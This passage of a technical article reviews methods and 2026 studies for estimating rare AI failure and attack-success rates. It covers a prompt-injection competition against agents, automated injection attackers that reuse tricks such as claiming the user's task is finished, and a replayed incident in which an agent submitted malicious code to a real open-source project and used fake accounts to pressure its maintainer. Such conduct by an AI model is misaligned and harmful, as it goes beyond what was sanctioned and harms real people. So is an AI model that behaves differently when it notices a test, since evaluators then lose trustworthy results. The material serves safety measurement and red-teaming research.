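The first term is large when failures remain rare. D measures how unevenly the alteration treats different failing rollouts, and it is zero if the alteration multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. In the example with two forms, the bracket is about 25,000, compared with about 10,000 for direct sampling, so the altered version is worse than no alteration. The tester can't detect this from the observed weights, because the rollouts with the largest weights are missing from the sample.

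### Building the altered version

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a language model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They also mix in some of the original model's token probabilities, or switch back to the original model partway through an answer, to keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven. For five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 altered rollouts per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones.

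The comparison excludes requests with no failures in the 10,000 ordinary rollouts, so it is less informative for the rarest failures. A request with a failure probability of p = 0.0001 would have a 37% chance of being excluded, and the average observed failure rate among such requests that remained would overstate p by nearly 60%.

Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once at temperature 0, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The 74% figure depends heavily on the judge, because wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 harmless answers would count most requests that the model always answered safely as failures.

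Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimated p. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings. The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings gave similar results. An accurate p for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the model handles the same request in other users' words.

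Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. Both sets contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this is evidence about new wordings rather than new requests.

Yang and colleagues train the altered version instead. Training rewards the model for moving towards the target event and penalises it for straying from the original model's behaviour. Their main test events are harmless stand-ins, such as whether a certain token appears in the output, for which they can calculate an accurate reference value. At each step of an ordinary rollout, the model assigns a probability to writing that token next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the token never appears in that rollout. Yang and colleagues could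 therefore check estimates of one in a billion, but many real failures can't be defined so simply.

### Reversing a safety fine-tune

A developer who has trained a model to avoid a failure still has the model from before that training, which fails more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolate from the trained model past the earlier one. For each possible next token, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability, then add m times the opposite change to the earlier model's log-probability. Setting m = −1 gives the trained model, m = 0 gives the earlier one, and raising m above 0 gives models that fail more and more often.

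In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. At m = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 rollouts. ALE chooses m by measuring how far the model's outputs in unlabelled rollouts have moved from the earlier model's, so the judge only has to label the final batch.

Importance sampling can convert that batch into an estimate for the trained model, but ALE mainly relies on extrapolation. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line as m changes. A second batch isn't necessary for finding the slope. The token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure would become less likely as m falls, and the average of these rates is the slope. If the failure rate is P* at m* and the slope is s, the estimate at m is

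P* · e^((m − m*) · s).

With an invented slope of 1.6, the trained model's estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 1 in 55,000. If the measured slope were 10% lower, the estimate would be 2.4 times as high, so small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate when extrapolating this far.

Across 41 failure rates that the researchers also measured directly, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three. The most useful results come from 12 of these, where the model wrote whole functions and could fail in several ways. For each one, Reichherzer and colleagues calculated what share of the failures in the large direct sample used code that also appeared among the amplified failures. These are five of the 12, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so that 1 is perfect:

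| Share of failures also seen under amplification | Direct failure rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The first two rows resemble the example with forms A and B. Reweighting gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low in the first row and 11 times too high in the second. Even the top of its 95% interval in the first row was 50 times too low. Extrapolation did better there because it doesn't need every form of failure to appear in the sample, provided that the overall failure rate follows the line. Its estimate was still eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth. A tester can't use the first column to choose between the methods, since filling it in takes the large sample that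 ALE is meant to avoid.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

*Splitting* runs the original agent but copies promising rollouts partway through. Suppose a failure has to pass through three stages, the last being the failure itself, and each has a 1% chance of following from the one before. Then p is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 rollouts, and about ten reach the first stage. Making 100 copies of each gives 1,000 rollouts again, about ten of which reach the second stage, and another round of copying produces about ten failures. The whole process takes 3,000 partial rollouts. The tester then multiplies the shares that passed each stage to estimate p. This estimate is noisier than one based on ten independent failures, because many of the failures descend from the same few early rollouts.

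*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that doesn't need clear stages. At several checkpoints, the method sorts partial answers into groups, copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, though the grouping does affect precision. The best results came from grouping early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a toxicity score.

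The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Rarest rates tested | Rollouts per estimate | Gain over direct sampling | If it misses a form of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 to 1,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts | Usually too low, occasionally far too high |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | 128, after training | Over 800 times on average below 1 in 10 million, including training | Usually too low, occasionally far too high |
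| Reichherzer and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | 1,024 labelled, plus an unlabelled scan | Replaces up to hundreds of thousands of labelled rollouts | Extrapolation may still be close |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1 in 80,000 | 14,336 | 0.18 to 2.16 times as efficient | Still right on average, but less precise |

The gains in the table aren't directly comparable. Direct sampling needs rollouts in proportion to 1/p, so a method has more room to beat it when the failure rate is one in a billion than when it is one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues also had better guidance for their search than most red teams would, because they knew exactly which token they were looking for. Even then, the 128-rollout estimates could be off by an average factor of about 16 at the edge of the 95% range.

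Liu and colleagues also tested the method of Angell and colleagues on their rarest task, estimating how often a very small model writes a toxic story. The spread of the results implies that the method was about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling, far below the gain that Angell and colleagues found on larger models and more common failures. The altered version may have suited this task badly, but the result suggests that a published gain may not carry over to a red team's own agent.

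The direct sample in that experiment had 1,048,576 rollouts but only about 13 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.7 times the reference value. Some of the estimates were within 1% of the reference, but the reference is too imprecise to confirm that they were that accurate.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the definition of failure changes. They prepared each method for a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The failure rate rose from 0.004% to 0.029%. Two methods that steer the model towards the original failures gave estimates of less than half the true rate, while the splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A red team that expects to revise its definition of harm therefore has a good reason to prefer splitting.

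None of these four tests involved an agent that calls tools. Importance sampling extends to such agents in principle, because the environment responds the same way to both versions and its probabilities cancel out of P(y)/Q(y). But the weight is still the product of the ratios for every token the agent writes. If each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the weight of a 1,000-token rollout would typically vary by a factor of about 24 in either direction. The methods also need token probabilities or internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually can't get.

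### Scoring an estimate of zero

At a failure rate of 1 in 80,000, direct sampling with 14,336 rollouts would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. The best version of splitting gave an estimate of zero in about 3% of runs. A fair comparison of methods has to penalize these zeros, but their error on a logarithmic scale is infinite. Leaving them out would favor methods that miss failures.

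Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is the integral of

(t − p)/(t + ε)^c

from t = p to t = e, where ε is a very small constant. Reporting the true probability always gives the lowest penalty. With c = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. With c = 2, the low estimate costs almost five times as much.

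They used it to compare methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models always chose the most likely token, so the randomness came from the inputs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a form of splitting that works on the model's internal activations beat the strongest alternative on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the alternative could win because it tended to overestimate. That bias may suit a red team deciding whether to release an agent better than one choosing which of many failures to fix first.

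### A lower bound that missed failures can't invalidate

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives a lower bound on p rather than an estimate of it. The method searches for harmful outputs, calculates the exact probability that the model would produce each one, and adds these probabilities up. The total can't exceed p, because p is the same sum over all harmful outputs. If a search finds three different harmful outputs with probabilities of 0.000002, 0.000001 and 0.0000005, then p is at least 0.0000035. Unlike a confidence bound, this bound holds with certainty, provided the judge is right that all three outputs are harmful.

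The lower bound on the failure probability is still valid if the search misses a form of failure, though it is lower than it could be. The search can use any method, including steering the model towards harmful text, because the probabilities are calculated with the original model. An exact binomial interval is less useful here because its lower limit stays at zero until the first failure appears.

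Long outputs are the main difficulty. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^(−30), and even billions of such answers add up to a negligible total. Nazeri and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that an answer remains harmful once any part of it is. They can then stop at the first harmful words and count every possible continuation at once. The assumption suits an agent that has already sent a resignation letter better than it suits a chatbot that might later correct itself.

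The method gives no upper bound, so it can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The zero-failure bound can supply an upper bound of about 0.0003 on p, with 95% confidence, after 10,000 rollouts without a failure. Combined with the lower bound from the three outputs above, this puts p between 0.0000035 and 0.0003. The range is wide, but it doesn't assume a beta distribution, a straight-line fit or an altered model that produces every kind of failure the original does.

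## Audits, public competitions and one replayed incident

Researchers could check the estimates of rare failures against very large samples, but most published attack success rates have not been checked this way. Two audits have examined whether these rates support the conclusions people draw from them.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which a team tries two jailbreaks on the same model, and its own method succeeds 65% of the time while a rival's succeeds 40% of the time. They use it to separate three claims. The first, that 65% is more than 40%, only describes the results. The second, that the team's method would also succeed more often on other prompts, is an inference from a sample. The third, that the team's method is better, is a judgement that depends on whether this success rate is the right thing to measure.

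They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that the measured rates are accurate estimates of those quantities. A precise definition of success isn't enough. A team could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

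Comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt fails the test of conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 prompts from MaliciousInstruct, a public dataset of harmful requests, at different temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so retrying gains little. A team that compared the best of 50 attempts at a high temperature with one attempt at a low temperature could mistake the benefit of retrying for a better attack.

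Who picks the most harmful answer affects the validity of the measurement. In one version of the experiment, the judge both picked that answer and decided whether it counted, so every answer gave it a chance of a false alarm. In another, a separate model picked one answer and the judge saw only that, which leaves one chance of a false alarm as long as the two models' errors are unrelated.

### The noise in 150 prompts

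Beyer and colleagues complain that the usual datasets are too small. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the exact binomial interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The same method gives 34% to 66% for 20 successes on 40 prompts, and 46% to 54% for 250 on 500.

Their calculation assumes a model that always gives the same answer, and they add that random answers bring extra noise. But random answers add no extra noise when a test runs each randomly drawn prompt once, because the variance of a single outcome is p̄(1 − p̄) regardless of how much of it comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between runs. The interval doesn't, however, account for similarity between prompts. Beyer and colleagues describe common datasets as highly repetitive, so 150 prompts may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

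More prompts wouldn't remove differences in implementation. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters added to the prompt, against Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the setup. A prompt counted as a success if any step of the optimisation worked:

| Change to the setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat template from Hugging Face instead of Meta | 85% |
| Looser character filter from the nanoGCG software | 78% |
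| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Noise could explain some of the spread between 71% and 85%, but the drop to 47% is much harder to explain that way. If a paper reports only "GCG on Llama 3.1 8B", readers cannot tell which of these setups was used.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which small samples were not the problem. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants planted text in emails, web pages and code files that agents would read, and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user. In total,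 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are successes divided by all attempts, and the overall rate is 3.2%. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

The concealment rule also affects the size of the gap between the two models. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the remaining checks in about half of those cases. Opus took it in about 2% and passed in about a quarter. Gemini's rate is therefore about 17 times Opus's for concealed attacks but only about eight times for harmful actions, and a developer worried about deleted files would care more about the gap in harmful actions.

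### How many attempts the competition is worth

The paper gives a rate of 4.82% for scenarios in which the agent calls tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would produce an interval of that width.

The attempts weren't independent. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and anyone who found an attack that worked could adapt it to other models and scenarios. The organisers removed exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, but an attack counted as new if one character changed. One participant used a template claiming that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel, and achieved 63 nearly identical successes with it across 21 scenarios and nine models.

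The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives a rough idea of the effective sample size if each participant is a cluster. Because participants made such different numbers of attempts, m should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of attempts, rather than the average of 585 attempts per participant. If the top 50 participants made about 4,780 attempts each and the other 414 made about 79 each, m is about 4,200. The real division was probably less even, which would make m larger.

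The published results don't include ρ, so the table shows a range:

| ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% margin around the 3.2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 271,588 | 0.07 points |
| 0.001 | 52,000 | 0.15 points |
| 0.01 | 6,300 | 0.4 points |
| 0.05 | 1,300 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 640 | 1.4 points |

If ρ were 0.05, participants' individual success rates would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. That seems plausible for a mix of beginners and prize-winners, so the competition may be equivalent to only about a thousand independent attempts for predicting how other participants would do. Clustering by scenario would reduce that number further for claims about new scenarios.

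The difference between the most and least vulnerable models is too large for clustering to explain. With ρ = 0.05 and the same concentration of effort on each model, the margins of error would be about 1.6 points for Gemini's 8.5% and 0.4 points for Opus's 0.5%. The ranking of models with similar rates is much less certain. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, received as many attempts as Opus, their rates would differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

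The models also weren't compared under the same conditions. Participants chose their own scenarios, three models couldn't read images and so were left out of the computer-use scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave. The organisers did hide the models' names, which stopped participants from picking a target by reputation.

### Running the winning attacks again

Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle them, to give the models more similar inputs. Opus again had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini, the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a rate of 45%, below Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). This collection is also biased, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus.

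The rerun also shows how many successes were lucky. During the competition, each attack got one judged run per model, which Dziemian and colleagues warn can be unreliable. When they reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

That figure gives a rough estimate of how much attacks differ from one another. The average failure probability among attacks that succeeded once is E[p²]/E[p], which equals

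p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄),

where ρ is now the correlation between two runs of the same attack. For Opus, p̄ is 0.005, so a rerun rate of one half implies a ρ of about 0.5. The estimate is loose, since the 44 attacks weren't a random sample of successes. Still, it suggests that most attempts on Opus had almost no chance and a few worked about half the time.

Dziemian and colleagues' rates include everyone's failed attempts in the average, so they are not an upper bound on how often the best attack can succeed. The paper calls them an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is reasonable as a point about information. But someone who already has one of the successful attacks on Opus has a chance of success closer to one in two than one in 200. Participants found at least one working attack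 on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

### Thousands of successes, few ideas

Automated attackers repeat themselves as well. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that an attack tool with more successes had produced a weaker defence. The research behind the story is by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*. They used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when the target agent obeys. They then trained the target, Qwen3-4B, to resist the successful injections, and attacked it in new ways:

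| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks hijacked at least once (of 560) | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Test tasks hijacked after defensive training (of 40) | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |

Both tools collected about 20 successful injections for every task they hijacked. He et al. argue that the tools found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and reused them in different words. Both tools get a bonus for variety, but the bonus is based on wording or on the randomness of the text, so rephrasing an old trick can earn it.

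The evidence that the larger collection made a worse defence is weak. Fisher's exact test on 19 and 11 tasks out of 40 gives a p-value of about 0.11, although both agents faced the same tasks, so a paired test might be more sensitive. He and colleagues found that the larger collection did worse in three of four settings, but the differences in the other three settings were one or two tasks each. Coin flips would go against the larger collection in at least three of four settings 31% of the time. The results do show that more successes don't guarantee a better defence.

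To test for repetition more directly, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection works, then condensed the descriptions into a small dictionary of strategies. A second model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained injections from ChatInject, an attack that neither tool had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off near 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving or fell slightly after the first 50 of 250 training steps. *PIPETTE*'s attacker earns extra reward for strategies missing from its dictionary, and its dictionary scored about 0.60.

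These scores are flawed measures of coverage. A growing collection can't cover fewer strategies, so the decline in PISmith's score must come partly from how the score is calculated. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies crowd rarer ones out of the dictionary. *PIPETTE*'s attacker also trains on a version of the score used in the comparison, though the comparison uses unseen injections.

Other tools also rely heavily on a few strategies. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of its examples. If those two contribute equally and the other five split the rest equally, the collection is only about as varied as one with three equally common strategies. GPT-Red, an OpenAI attacker, also settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

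An average success rate can't reveal a weakness to a technique that the test leaves out. *AutoPI* gives an example from Anthropic, which trained a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that users pasted in. A test using only tool results would have shown only improvement.

### What a published rate has to state

The figures below all go by the name of attack success rate, but they measure different things:

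| Evaluation | Published rate | Share of what | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's hijacking test | 57% and 80% | Attacks, averaged over five malicious tasks | 1 and 25 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% to 8.5% | Attempts by human attackers | 1 |
| He and colleagues, during attack training | 25% to 69% | Tasks hijacked at least once | Many, over 250 training steps |
| He and colleagues, after defensive training | 12.5% to 47.5% | Tasks hijacked by the strongest of three attacks | 1 for one attack, about 250 for the other two |

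One of the attacks in the last row keeps its candidate injections in a MAP-Elites grid and generates new ones from them. An agent that such a search hijacks on 27.5% of tasks might still resist nearly every individual attempt.

The same details matter in a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. For example, Anthropic used Shade, a learned attacker from Gray Swan AI, for its Claude Opus 4.5 card. Readers of such a result need to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether it could adapt between them, and what the developer treated as an independent trial.

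### Replaying an attack on a real software project

Sometimes an agent fails without anyone attacking it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of the ten came from 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%.

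In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack.

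Long runs don't fit in a model's memory, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers summarized the run up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of the first model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

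With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it attacked in every observed replay, even with 16 pieces added. When the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%). The explicit instruction clearly had a large effect, but 25 replays are too few to tell whether the remaining risk is one in 20 or one in four.

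Replaying one incident is a good way to study causes because the history stays the same apart from the edits. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the edits or from chance. The replays also rule out the possibility that the original attack was an unlucky draw at the last moment, since most replays would then have ended differently.

The replays estimate how likely the model is to attack from one point in a run, not from the start of a task. UK AISI chose this run because the model attacked, and the replays begin just before it did. The overall probability is the chance of reaching that point, which the replays don't measure, multiplied by the chance of attacking from there. All 25 replays also share one history, so they repeatedly sample what happens at that moment but cover only one of the situations in which Mythos 5 might attack somebody.

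### From one incident to 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its main stated reason in the runs where it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
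|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A rate of 0.3% requires at least about 290 runs, so each scenario apparently ran about three times. If runs of the same scenario were independent, the 95% margin around Mythos 5's 60% would be about 5.5 points. If they always gave the same result, it would be about 9.6 points. Either way, Mythos 5 attacked more often than GPT-6 Astra, while the rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistically indistinguishable from each other. By the same reasoning, the upper bound on the delivery rate for a model with no deliveries is between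 1% and 3% for scenarios like these.

Two of the low rates may understate how often the models would attack. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack seemed impractical, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context before it finished, so a longer test could have found more attacks.

Some models also recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may not reliably predict what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a possible alignment test while working (2% of runs), but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates could mean that they are safer or that they are better at noticing tests. Running the same scenarios more times would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which explanation is right.
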